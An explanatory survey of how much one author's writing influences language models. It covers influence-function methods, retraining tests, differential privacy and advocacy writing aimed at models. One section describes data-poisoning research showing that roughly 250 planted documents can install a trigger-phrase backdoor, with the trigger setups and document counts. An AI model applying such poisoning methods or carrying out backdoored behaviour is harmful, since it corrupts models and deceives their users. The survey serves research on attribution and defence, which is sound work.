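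A benchmark's ordinary margin of error reflects only the limited number of test questions, so it doesn't cover variation between training runs. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variance between runs was about twice the variance from sampling questions. Repeating the training with the same data and recipe but different seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training, shows how much results can differ by chance.

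Ilyas and Engstrom remove the randomness by fixing the seed and the data order, then predict how that run would have gone with different data. This suits a contributor who wants to know how her work changed one released model. To measure her average effect, an auditor would have to repeat the calculation over many seeds.

The average can also miss an contributor's influence, because, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues show, some data change the spread of results between runs without necessarily changing the average. For example, every run without an author's essays might favour her side of a dispute in half its answers, while among runs with them, half might always favour it and the other half never. *f-INE* (2025) therefore defines influence by how easily one can tell runs with the data from runs without it.

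Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested how well MAGIC's scores predict the effect of removing training data when a model is trained from scratch. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights on web text mixed with arithmetic. Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the backward pass grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step, and 44.7 percent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but when the team removed some of the data and retrained, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Over 100-step stretches from a saved checkpoint of the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

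A hundred steps is a very small part of a pretraining run. If our author's 2.7 million tokens were spread evenly across the nearly 700,000 batches of the larger Olmo 3 model, 100 steps would include about 390 of them. The choice of steps also matters. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 versions of the Pythia models and measured how far each text's update moved the weights towards their final values. Literary texts contributed relatively more to this movement early in training, and scientific and technical texts contributed more later.

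Even the accurate scores applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same 512-token blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. The pattern across broad kinds of data, such as worked examples and plain web text, did repeat. A list of an author's "most influential essays" may therefore hold for only one run, and it is safer to measure the influence of her work as a whole.

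### Why essays don't add up to an author

The influence formula scores a group by adding its members' scores. This is a result of the approximation, and the effects of real retraining don't simply add up, as in the example of the ten essays with the same argument. To account for such overlap, Heo and colleagues add a term for every pair of documents, which is positive when the two affect f in similar ways. On six combinations of datasets and small models, their estimate matched the order of retraining results substantially better than the plain sum did. They also used it to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, but that tests whether the chosen data are useful, which is easier than predicting the effect of removing one person's data.

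A group of documents can also have a total effect near zero, either because each document has little effect or because strong effects cancel out (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026, *Groups Don't Move as One*). The second might happen with an author who changed her mind halfway through her career. Choi, Heo and colleagues split a group into clusters with similar estimated effects and weight each cluster separately. This gave better estimates than the plain sum, although they checked the estimates on small classifiers, against a mathematical stand-in for retraining.

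Lee and colleagues found that blocks of worked examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 percent, and that their average score was near zero. That score did not show that the group could be removed without harm. When the team continued training without any worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. The worked examples had the same layout as the test, so part of this gap reflects familiarity with the format. They also made up an eighth of the data, a share no individual has in a large corpus.

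### Do the scores predict real deletions?

Some methods can predict how removing training data will change a model, mostly in fine-tuning. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 percent subsets of the instruction data for Gemma-2B and retrained with the same seed. The predictions of their method, MAGIC, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Li and colleagues tested a model whose fine-tuning data had taught it to give wrong answers in response to a hidden trigger. The trigger worked 80.9 percent of the time, but only about 5 percent after they removed the 10 percent of examples that the best method scored highest.

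In that second test, the planted examples were the model's only source for the behaviour. A person's influence is usually harder to isolate. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how often four models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence scores to select 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning examples, then deleted those examples or doubled their weight. The effects were unstable, no better than with random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the selected examples had a strong and lasting effect, larger than rewriting random ones. The scores were therefore useful for choosing where new content would matter, but not for telling an author what deleting her existing content would do.

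In the most direct test in pretraining, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed every sentence they could find that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or supported a chosen fact, and trained again. They then checked whether the removed sentences had the highest influence scores in the model trained on all the data. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed. For facts, the figure was at most 35 percent. Many of the other high-scoring sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France. These may also have helped the model, since it can learn which names are common and guess.

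Removing the supporting sentences also had less effect than one might expect. The model trained on 5.6 billion tokens had learned roughly 113 of the 601 facts with enough support in its data, and the model retrained without those sentences lost only 52 of those 113. Some of this may be chance, since the experiment used a single training seed. But the result suggests that a model can often still answer a question about a person after the developer removes the sentences that state the answer.

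Tracing a fact to the documents that taught it is harder when more documents repeat it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that the tracing method EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The share recovered by another method, TRAK, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. BM25, a search formula that counts shared words, did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

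Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging across words, since only a few words in each document carried the fact. They changed the loss so that words the model predicts confidently still count, and scored each document by its few highest-scoring words. These changes raised the share recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points. They should also help measure an author's influence when it comes from one sentence in a long essay.

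For style, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reversed the procedure. They trained a small model on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg and had it generate a passage. They then trained one copy of the model slightly towards that passage and another away from it, and looked for the training passages whose loss differed most between the copies. Retraining without the top 20, 50 or 100 of these made the generated passage harder to predict than retraining without passages chosen by other methods. However, they ran this check on only four generated passages, and a single author can make up a very large share of a corpus that small.

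### A procedure for one author

The auditor needs the model's weights and at least a sample of its training data, so outsiders need an open model such as Olmo 3.

1. Fix the behaviour before calculating anything. For the author who writes about a fishing port, f could be the model's preference for right over wrong answers to 200 questions about the port. Comparing right with wrong removes much of the effect of format. For a value or a trait, a single test answer tends to pick out documents with similar wording. Kowal and colleagues instead use a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait. A simplified version takes 57 seconds per 1,000 training examples, compared with 1,161 for an ordinary influence function.

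2. Treat her whole body of work as the unit, including copies. Record the scores of individual documents as well, to see whether large positive and negative ones cancel.

3. Choose the method by the question. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three that Sindlinger and colleagues tested in pretraining, and MAGIC suits short fine-tuning runs. Where the model is small enough, retrain. Run BM25 too, because a method that can't beat a word search adds little.

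4. Score the same controls as in the tests for stored text: her unpublished pieces and other writers in her field. The formula produces a number for any text, whether or not the model trained on it, so a high score is not evidence of membership.

5. Train about five models on unchanged data to estimate the standard deviation of f between runs. To detect an effect of a given size at two standard errors, each side of the comparison needs about 8 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² runs.

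6. Validate by retraining without about 50 different groups of documents, on a smaller model or from a saved checkpoint if the full run costs too much. Some of the groups should be the complete works of other authors, since random documents don't repeat one another the way one person's essays do. Compare the size of the predicted and actual changes as well as their order, because predictions that are all ten times too large still have a perfect rank correlation.

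A score is probably noise if its sign changes from seed to seed, or if her unpublished pieces score as high as her published ones. It is also suspect if an unrelated behaviour produces the same ranking of documents, which suggests the method is responding to length or format. If the predictions fail the retraining check, the auditor has not measured her influence, and so should not report it as zero.

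## How much one contributor can matter, and how to set a ceiling

An author's influence on a model might depend on her share of the corpus or on how many documents she wrote. The influence formula supports the first view because it divides each document's effect by the total number of documents, so doubling everyone else's writing would halve her influence. On the second view, a few hundred documents would have the same effect in a huge corpus as in a small one. Good experimental evidence supports the second view, at least for some behaviours, and the two views are easier to reconcile than they seem.

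### Share of the corpus and share of the topic

In the earlier example, a contributor wrote 100 of a million documents. Hers had the value 2 and the rest had the value 0, so the model's single weight settled at 0.0002. Suppose the model has a second weight that only documents about one fishing port affect, and that there are 150 of these, all 100 of hers and 50 by other people. This weight settles at 1.33, and without her it would be 0. She wrote 0.01 percent of the corpus but two thirds of the documents about the port, so her influence on the second weight is about 6,700 times her influence on the first.

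Adding another million documents on other subjects to the corpus lowers her general weight to 0.0001 but leaves her port weight at 1.33. The port weight falls only if the corpus gains more documents about the port by other people. With 5,000 of these instead of 50, it would be 0.04.

The example is an extreme case, because real language models don't keep a separate weight for each topic, and what a model learns about other harbours also affects what it predicts about this one. But it suggests that an auditor should estimate both shares. In an open corpus, a keyword search gives a rough figure for the topic.

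### Two hundred and fifty documents

The strongest evidence that the number of documents matters comes from research on data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change the resulting model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to make models write nonsense whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and behave normally otherwise.

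The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. They trained every combination with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

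The team measured the habit by having each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and here an increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 planted documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the habit did not take hold with 100.

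The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-weight model, a twentyfold fall in share that made no clear difference.

These outcomes alone don't quite support the title's "near-constant". The team tested no number of documents between 100 and 250, so the minimum could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest undetected. However, models of different sizes also picked up the habit at similar stages of training, especially with 500 documents, which would be surprising if larger models needed many more.

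In a smaller set of experiments, Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of planted examples more finely from that of their share of the data. They resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the planted share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on. The model needed more planted examples in total when batches contained many of them, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of separate training steps on such material. In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share.

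Our author has published over six times as many tokens as those 250 documents contained, but that doesn't mean she could change a model's outlook. The planted documents all taught the same response to the same phrase. Presumably no other document contained that phrase, so the model learned about it only from them, however large the corpus was. Many other people have written about a value such as concern for animals, and some of them disagree with her, so she supplies only a small part of what the model learns about it. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow response to a rare trigger, not whether 250 essays can change a value. Their largest training set was also less than a fiftieth the size of the Apertus corpus.

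### When other people's data strengthen an effect

Adding other people's documents can strengthen a contributor's influence instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples that all mentioned one user name and could pass on a trait, such as answering in German. After training on 5,000 of these examples alone, Qwen3-8B never answered that user in German. After training on the same 5,000 along with 100,000 ordinary examples of the same task, it answered that user in German 72 percent of the time, and never did so for users with other names.

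The effect also occurred with more ordinary text. After fine-tuning on 600 examples that used obsolete bird names, the model answered the named user in a nineteenth-century persona at most 10 percent of the time. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the rate to 72 percent.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary examples provide a contrast. If every example has both the task and the name, the model has no way to tell which of them goes with the trait. The ordinary examples have the task but neither the name nor the trait, which leaves the name. They describe this with a simple regression model. When the ordinary examples match the task exactly, it gives

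strength of the trait = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n + c/(a + m))

Here n is the number of trait examples and m is the number of ordinary ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With the team's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 trait examples have a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 ordinary examples. As m grows without limit, the strength approaches 1 ÷ (1 + c/n), which depends on the number of trait examples, not their share of the data.

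This formula leaves out batch size, which turned out to matter. With 100,000 ordinary examples and batches of 128, the model never answered in German after 400 trait examples. After 500 it did so 18 percent of the time at the end of training, and after 1,500 it did so 70 percent of the time. The team then varied the batch size and the amount of ordinary data:

| Trait examples | Ordinary examples | Batch size | Trait examples per batch | Highest rate of German answers in each run (%) |
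|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100,000 | 64 | 0.32 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 128 | 0.64 | 30, 0, 0 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 256 | 1.27 | 24, 2, 24 |
| 500 | 25,000 | 128 | 2.51 | 10, 24 |
| 500 | 200,000 | 128 | 0.32 | 0, 2 |
| 1,500 | 400,000 | 128 | 0.48 | 42 to 62 |

With 500 trait examples, the effect became unreliable or vanished when batches averaged fewer than one example each. But 1,500 examples still produced the effect when there was only about one for every two batches, so one per batch isn't a general requirement. Most batches in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs must also have contained none of the 250 documents. Results varied a lot between repeats of the same setting, so 500 is a rough threshold.

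Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and did not test pretraining. If something similar happens in pretraining, a model could learn what is distinctive about an author partly because it also trained on many comparable pieces by other people. An auditor who trained a small model on the author's essays alone would then underestimate her influence.

### What a small share does to average performance

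The experiments above looked for one specific habit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a small share of bad data affects a model's overall performance on ordinary text. Call the share p. If the loss is smooth and training has reached a true minimum, then for small p

shift in the weights ≈ p × a constant

rise in average loss ≈ p² × another constant

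The shift is the same kind as in the derivation of the influence function. The average loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only with the square of the shift. In the one-weight example, the contributor's 100 documents move the weight by 0.0002 but raise the average loss on everyone else's documents by only 0.00000002. Twice as many documents would roughly double the shift and quadruple the rise in loss.

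A general benchmark score is therefore a poor way to detect one person's influence. A particular behaviour, such as which side of a dispute the model favours, is usually not at a minimum, so it can change in direct proportion to the shift in the weights.

Halder and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion weights, on text with varying shares of corruption, and compared each with a matching model trained on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law, C × pᵃ, where p is the share of corrupted text. The exponent a was not a whole number, so these models did not follow the square law. It also drifted during training and differed between model sizes.

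Any estimate for one person depends heavily on the exponent a. Cutting a share from 1 percent to one in a million would reduce the effect 100 million times if a is 2, 10,000 times if a is 1, and only 100 times if a is 0.5. But the team used larger shares than poisoning studies usually do, and they warn that the law may not hold for arbitrarily small ones. No one can yet use the law to estimate how much a single author affects a model's overall quality.

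Their explanation for the odd exponents resembles the contrast between corpus and topic. They solved a simplified model in which the data fall into many separate directions and rare examples carry much of the information. When each direction has only a few examples, bad data badly distort the few directions they reach and do not affect the rest, but when each has many, the good data dilute the bad everywhere. With the rarity of the most informative examples fixed at one setting, the exponent is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, and simulations matched these results. Applying the result to language models requires further assumptions that the team has not proved.

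### Differential privacy

None of these findings puts a firm limit on what one contributor can do. Differential privacy does, if the developer builds it into training. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one protected unit, such as one document. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

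probability that training on D gives a model in S ≤ e^ε × (probability that training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means a lower ceiling. This ε is unrelated to the extra weight in the influence formula. The parameter δ is a small allowance for failure, which developers usually set below one divided by the number of protected units.

S could be the set of models that recommend giving up meat in more than half their answers. Suppose 1 percent of training runs without a certain document would produce such a model. If ε is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4, so at most 7.4 percent of runs with the document would produce one. If ε is 0.1, the ceiling is 1.1 percent. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how much rarer a document can make an outcome, too. Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong. But when ε is 10, e^ε is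 about 22,000, so the inequality by itself rules out very little.

The definition also limits membership inference. Let S be the models on which a test flags the document. If ε is 2 and the test has a false positive rate of 1 percent, its true positive rate can't exceed about 7.4 percent, no matter how well designed the test is or how much the tester knows about the other data. The definition limits the trace too, because for any behaviour f that yields a number from 0 to 1, the average with the document is at most e^ε times the average without it, plus δ.

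### Clipping and noise

Developers usually achieve this with a method called DP-SGD, which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch and calculate the gradient of every example separately.
2. Clip the gradients. If one is longer than a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit.
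3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights as usual.

Without clipping, a very unusual essay might have a gradient 40 times longer than the limit and move the weights 40 times as far as the limit allows. Clipping caps that movement, and the noise hides whether the essay was in the batch. Accounting software calculates the total ε from the noise, the batch size and the number of steps.

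Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, shows how a model can still learn under these conditions. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that it trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, and that the noise for each weight had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping limit. If the limit is 1, a single sequence can add at most 1 to the sum for any weight, which is not much more than the noise. But if every sequence in the batch pushes a weight by 0.001 in the same direction, together they add about 518. The model therefore learns grammar and widely repeated facts easily, but little of what is peculiar to one sequence.

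The noise makes training much less efficient. McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights under different amounts of noise. For a given amount of computation, the best model was typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. Sometimes extra computation barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a higher ε. They measure the amount of data by the number of individuals, so if the guarantee is to protect each person, a thousand more posts from the same people would not count as more data.

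### Ten sequences from one person

VaultGemma's guarantee is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 0.00000000011 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. The developers packed text into sequences of this fixed length, so one sequence can hold several short documents, and a long document can span several sequences. A 2,000-word essay takes up at least three sequences, so the guarantee doesn't cover the essay as a whole or its author.

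Suppose someone's writing fills ten sequences. To compare training with and without her, remove the sequences one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e², so removing all ten can change it by a factor of up to

(e²)¹⁰ = e²⁰ ≈ 485 million

Her personal ε is 20, and δ grows to about 0.008. An outcome that would occur in one of 485 million runs without her could be nearly certain with her, so the guarantee excludes nothing she might care about. It fails well before ten sequences:

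| Sequences by one person | ε for the person | Largest factor | Ceiling on an outcome with a 1 percent chance without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 percent |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 55 percent |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | over 99 percent |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | over 99 percent |
| 2,600 | 5,200 | a number with over 2,000 digits | over 99 percent |

The last row shows the result for our author with her 2 million words. The same calculation shows why protecting each sequence gives no useful guarantee against the documents of Souly and colleagues, because they would fill at least 410 sequences and all push the model in the same direction.

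She may have little influence even when the guarantee is useless. Ponomareva and colleagues note that this kind of conversion, called group privacy, can give a very loose bound. Training still clips the gradient from each of her sequences and adds noise, so ten of them probably change the model far less than the bound allows, but the developer can't guarantee that.

The alternative is user-level privacy, which treats everything from one person as a single unit. An ε of 2 then covers all her writing together, whether she wrote one page or a thousand. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend it when people contribute many records. In their example of a banking assistant, protecting each conversation separately may not stop a model from memorizing an account number that a customer mentions in several conversations.

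Even user-level privacy does not cover what other people write about someone. If five neighbours post a woman's home address, a guarantee for her own account does not extend to their posts. Full protection would require labels linking every record to every person it concerns, and Ponomareva and colleagues say such labels essentially never exist.

### What VaultGemma lost

VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8 percent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy. On easy school science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8 percent and Gemma 3 1B scored 71.3 percent. GPT-2, a much older model with 1.5 billion weights, scored 6.0 percent on TriviaQA and 51.1 percent on the science questions. Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from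 roughly five years earlier.

Some of the gap comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older design and training recipe. But the steep loss on factual questions fits Feldman's argument that accuracy on rare cases requires memorizing individual examples. A fact that appears in only a few documents is hard to learn when training limits each document's effect and obscures it with noise.

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50 exactly or nearly so. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma, but found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. The test covers only exact or near-exact recall.

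### Contribution limits and duplicates

A developer can make a privacy guarantee more useful to individuals by limiting how many records each person contributes. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) frames the task as keeping as many records as possible while tying no user to more than b of them. Shared records make this harder, because an email with one sender and four recipients counts toward all five people's limits. The paper's algorithm spreads the work over many machines and allows different limits for different users.

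With a limit of ten sequences, the simple conversion gives a personal ε of 2 only if each sequence has an ε of 0.2, which takes much more noise. The limit would also discard 99.6 percent of our author's work, which suits her if she wants to leave little behind but not if she publishes to influence future models. The developer also needs to know who wrote what, and pseudonyms, guest posts and reposts make that difficult on the open web.

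Duplicates weaken a per-sequence guarantee just as a large body of work does. VaultGemma's training mix could include a document up to seven times, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. Each repeat counts as a separate unit under its guarantee. A short post that fills one sequence and appears seven times therefore has an ε of 14 instead of 2, which raises the factor e^ε from 7.4 to 1.2 million.

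Removing duplicates brings the post back to an ε of 2, as long as the developer doesn't deliberately repeat it afterwards. It can't do this for ten essays that make the same argument in different words. Without clipping and noise, deduplication makes memorization less likely but doesn't set a ceiling.

### Why the same ε can hide very different models

An auditor still needs to test a privately trained model for stored text, because ε limits what training could have done and doesn't measure what it did. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same data with the same ε, varying only the batch size, number of steps and learning rate. They kept the copies that learned the task well.

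One experiment used invented author profiles, which the team paraphrased to make the dataset four times as large. The team then asked the models which genre each author wrote in. At an ε of 8, some copies of Llama-2-7b gave the right genre for more than 80 percent of the authors, while others had learned very little. Both results are compatible with the guarantee, since e⁸ is about 3,000 and the paraphrases spread each fact over several protected examples.

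The copies differed more as the model, the dataset and ε grew. Settings that made the model more accurate also tended to make it memorize more, so a developer who tunes for accuracy at a fixed ε may weaken privacy in practice. Hu and colleagues also point out that a model may fail a privacy test that another model with a higher ε passes, so a regulator could not certify models by ε alone.

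## Judging whether published writing moves a model's values

Many writers who publish with AI readers in mind care more about what a model recommends or defends than about whether it can recite their work.

### The case for writing to models

Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, argues that people who keep their writing off the web erase their facts, values, preferences and identity from future models. Gwern would pay to have gwern.net in training corpora, and expects early text to matter most because later models will learn partly from text that earlier models generated. As evidence of influence, Gwern says that current models sometimes adopt a "Gwern" mentor persona in conversations about language models. Janus, another pseudonymous writer, traces this persona to Gwern's early writing about GPT-3. This evidence is anecdotal, and the persona could also come from what other people have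 written about Gwern. The American Scholar notes that the argument depends on whether early influence compounds or is diluted as models improve.

Cowen gives more practical reasons in his 2025 newspaper column, *If you are reading this, AI, please be kind*. He already uses language models at least ten times as much as Google and expects others to do the same, so persuading a model even slightly would extend a writer's reach. He recommends making the writing free to read and being nice to AI systems, because he conjectures that they have learned human norms of returning favours. He advises people who want to be remembered to write about many subjects, including what upsets them and what they treasure.

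Scott Alexander has a different answer to each of his three motives. On teaching models what he knows, he says GPT sometimes refers him to his own blog posts, but that in a few years models will review the evidence as well as he does. He has no practical objection to leaving enough of himself for a simulation, but finds the idea creepy. He also doubts that even a superintelligence could recover one individual, because many people share a style and a set of opinions. If the aim is to let a future system consult his values, a short list of moral opinions might work as well as a writing career.

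### Drowned or superfluous

Alexander mainly objects to writing for AI in order to persuade it. His example in Astral Codex Ten is an essay arguing for atheism. He expects companies to train models to be neutral on religion, and he expects any other values they train in to shape the models' religious opinions too. He then considers what happens if this training changes or stops working. If the model takes a weighted average of its corpus, one essay is outweighed by millennia of writing about religion, though a few people might flood the corpus with thousands of novels promoting their view. If the model reasons about religion for itself, a superintelligent one will think far beyond anything the essay could add. Alexander therefore asks what theory of AI motivation would still allow a good essay to make a difference.

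The objection is strongest for religion, one of the subjects people have written about most. But our author could have written a large share of all the text about her fishing port. She may also have recorded facts nobody else wrote down, which a model couldn't recover by reasoning. It might work out the arguments for protecting the harbour, but it can't deduce what the crews used to do with undersized fish. The objection applies most strongly to an essayist who argues a familiar case from familiar facts.

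Whether models average their training data is something researchers can test. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built post-training datasets in which the share of answers from one group, p, ran from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They then trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and measured

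agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

If a model averaged its data, its agreement would equal p. When the models answered directly, they amplified the majority's view on questions covered in training, so their agreement was further from one half than p was. On questions not covered in training, agreement followed the mixture mainly between 30 and 70 percent and levelled off outside that range. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement on the covered questions stayed close to p.

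An essay might be more likely to shift a model's values on an evenly divided question than on one where a large majority disagrees with it. Reasoning also brought these models closer to the average of their data. But survey answers from small models are poor evidence about a superintelligence, and 10 percent of a dataset is far more than one person supplies.

Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, agrees with Alexander that writing to shape a model's personality is pointless. He expects AI companies would take control of the process if it did work. He writes for models anyway, because his ideas can reach people through them. For example, GPT-5 calls coordination work "glue work", a term the engineer Tanya Reilly popularized in a talk. Models train on far more discussion of such a talk than on the talk itself. An auditor who removed only Reilly's own words from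 the training data might find that the model still used her term.

Goedecke advises writers to publish more, without a paywall, and to keep writing in their normal style. He doubts that being nice to AI systems helps, any more than being nice to Google raises a page's ranking.

### 125 edits to Wikipedia

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied a real attempt to influence models. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a small group of volunteers, add sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as restaurant chains and politicians. The study covers 125 of their edits on 115 pages. The researchers wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's welfare policy is, and 90 general questions about the same organisations and people, such as how many stores the supermarket has.

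The first test used 36 of the volunteers' sections and 36 other sections from the same articles, such as company histories. For each question, the team ranked all 72 sections with TrackStar, the gradient-similarity method, on Llama 3.1 8B. The volunteers' sections took 68 percent of the top five places for the welfare questions and 52 percent for the general ones, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

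For the second test, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 texts from the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They calculated each document's influence with MAGIC and repeated the process with five random seeds. With every seed, the ten documents with the most influence on the welfare questions all came from the edits. For the general questions, four to six of the top ten did. Sections with specific, dated commitments, such as a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2027, tended to rank high. Short statements of a politician's position ranked low.

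The last test compared two fine-tuned copies of the same model, one trained on the 118 edits and the other on the 118 control passages. Training on the edits lowered the model's perplexity on the animal-welfare text by 29 percent, from 11.9 to 8.4. That was 32 percent lower than the control copy's perplexity of 12.4.

### Topic or author

These results show that text about animal welfare affects how a model predicts text about animal welfare, but not that these volunteers changed any model's values.

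None of the control passages was chosen to be about animal welfare, so a method that only matched topics would also rank the volunteers' sections first for welfare questions. The study doesn't report whether an ordinary word search does just as well. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the edits with welfare text by other people could separate the volunteers' framing from the topic. A high TrackStar score also doesn't show that Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the edits.

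In the second test, the edits made up half the training documents. If the average edit is 200 tokens long, all 125 would account for one token in 600 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Within the experiment, MAGIC perfectly ranked the effects of removing five subsets of documents in each of the ten runs. A perfect ranking of five would happen by chance once in 120 tries. That is much weaker evidence than the paper's p-value of less than 10⁻²³ for each run suggests, but ten perfect rankings in a row are convincing. They confirm the scores for a run of about 59 training steps, but the experiment didn't test pretraining.

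All three tests measured prediction. MAGIC estimated how the documents changed the model's loss on the questions, and no one read the answers. According to the paper's abstract, the perplexity test used text held out from training, but according to its methods section, the team scored the two sets of text it had trained the models on. The lower perplexity may therefore partly reflect memory of those passages.

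Brazilek and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the edits have already shaped the largest commercial models. They assume that Wikipedia text counts three times as much as other text and that training passes over it three times. They then compare a corpus of 15 trillion tokens with one of 1 trillion:

15 trillion ÷ (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

After further arguments, they put the dilution at two to five times. This calculation has the wrong starting point, because they measured the effects by fine-tuning on 236 documents. The dilution to estimate is from half of that dataset to a tiny part of a trillion-token corpus, where they never measured the edits' effect.

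They also argue that news reports and press releases reinforce the edits by repeating the same facts. That makes the model more likely to learn the facts, but removing the edits might then have little effect on the model, as with the two columnists who reported the same fact.

The team has a stake in the result. Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and the paper discloses its authors' affiliations with animal welfare research organisations. It also recommends Wikipedia editing to advocacy groups as a cheap way to influence AI. This is a reason for an independent team to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

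Other editors can also remove the additions before a developer next collects Wikipedia's text. Commenters on *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, raised this possibility. They also pointed out that Wikipedia forbids recruiting people to sway its decisions. Another commenter replied that the rule concerns disputes between editors and still allows people to invite others to improve articles.

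### Which sentences shift a preference

A companion study by the same lead researcher, *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), is a better test of values and casts doubt on the Wikipedia study's methods. The researchers wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. The passages in each pair describe the same kind of situation but differ in one feature, such as whether they use moral words. For each of ten features, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 matching passages without it. They did this with five seeds on each of two models, producing 200 fine-tuned copies.

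They tested each copy on 50 questions with two prepared answers. Both answers mention the animals' welfare and share most of their vocabulary on the subject, but only one sides with the animals. The measure was

preference = average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer − average log-probability per token of the other answer

Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B had a preference of 0.774, meaning that on average it made each token of the pro-welfare answer about 2.2 times as probable as each token of the other answer. The table shows how much higher or lower the preference was after training on passages with each feature than after training on passages without it.

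| Feature of the passages | Llama, 1 billion weights | Mistral, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
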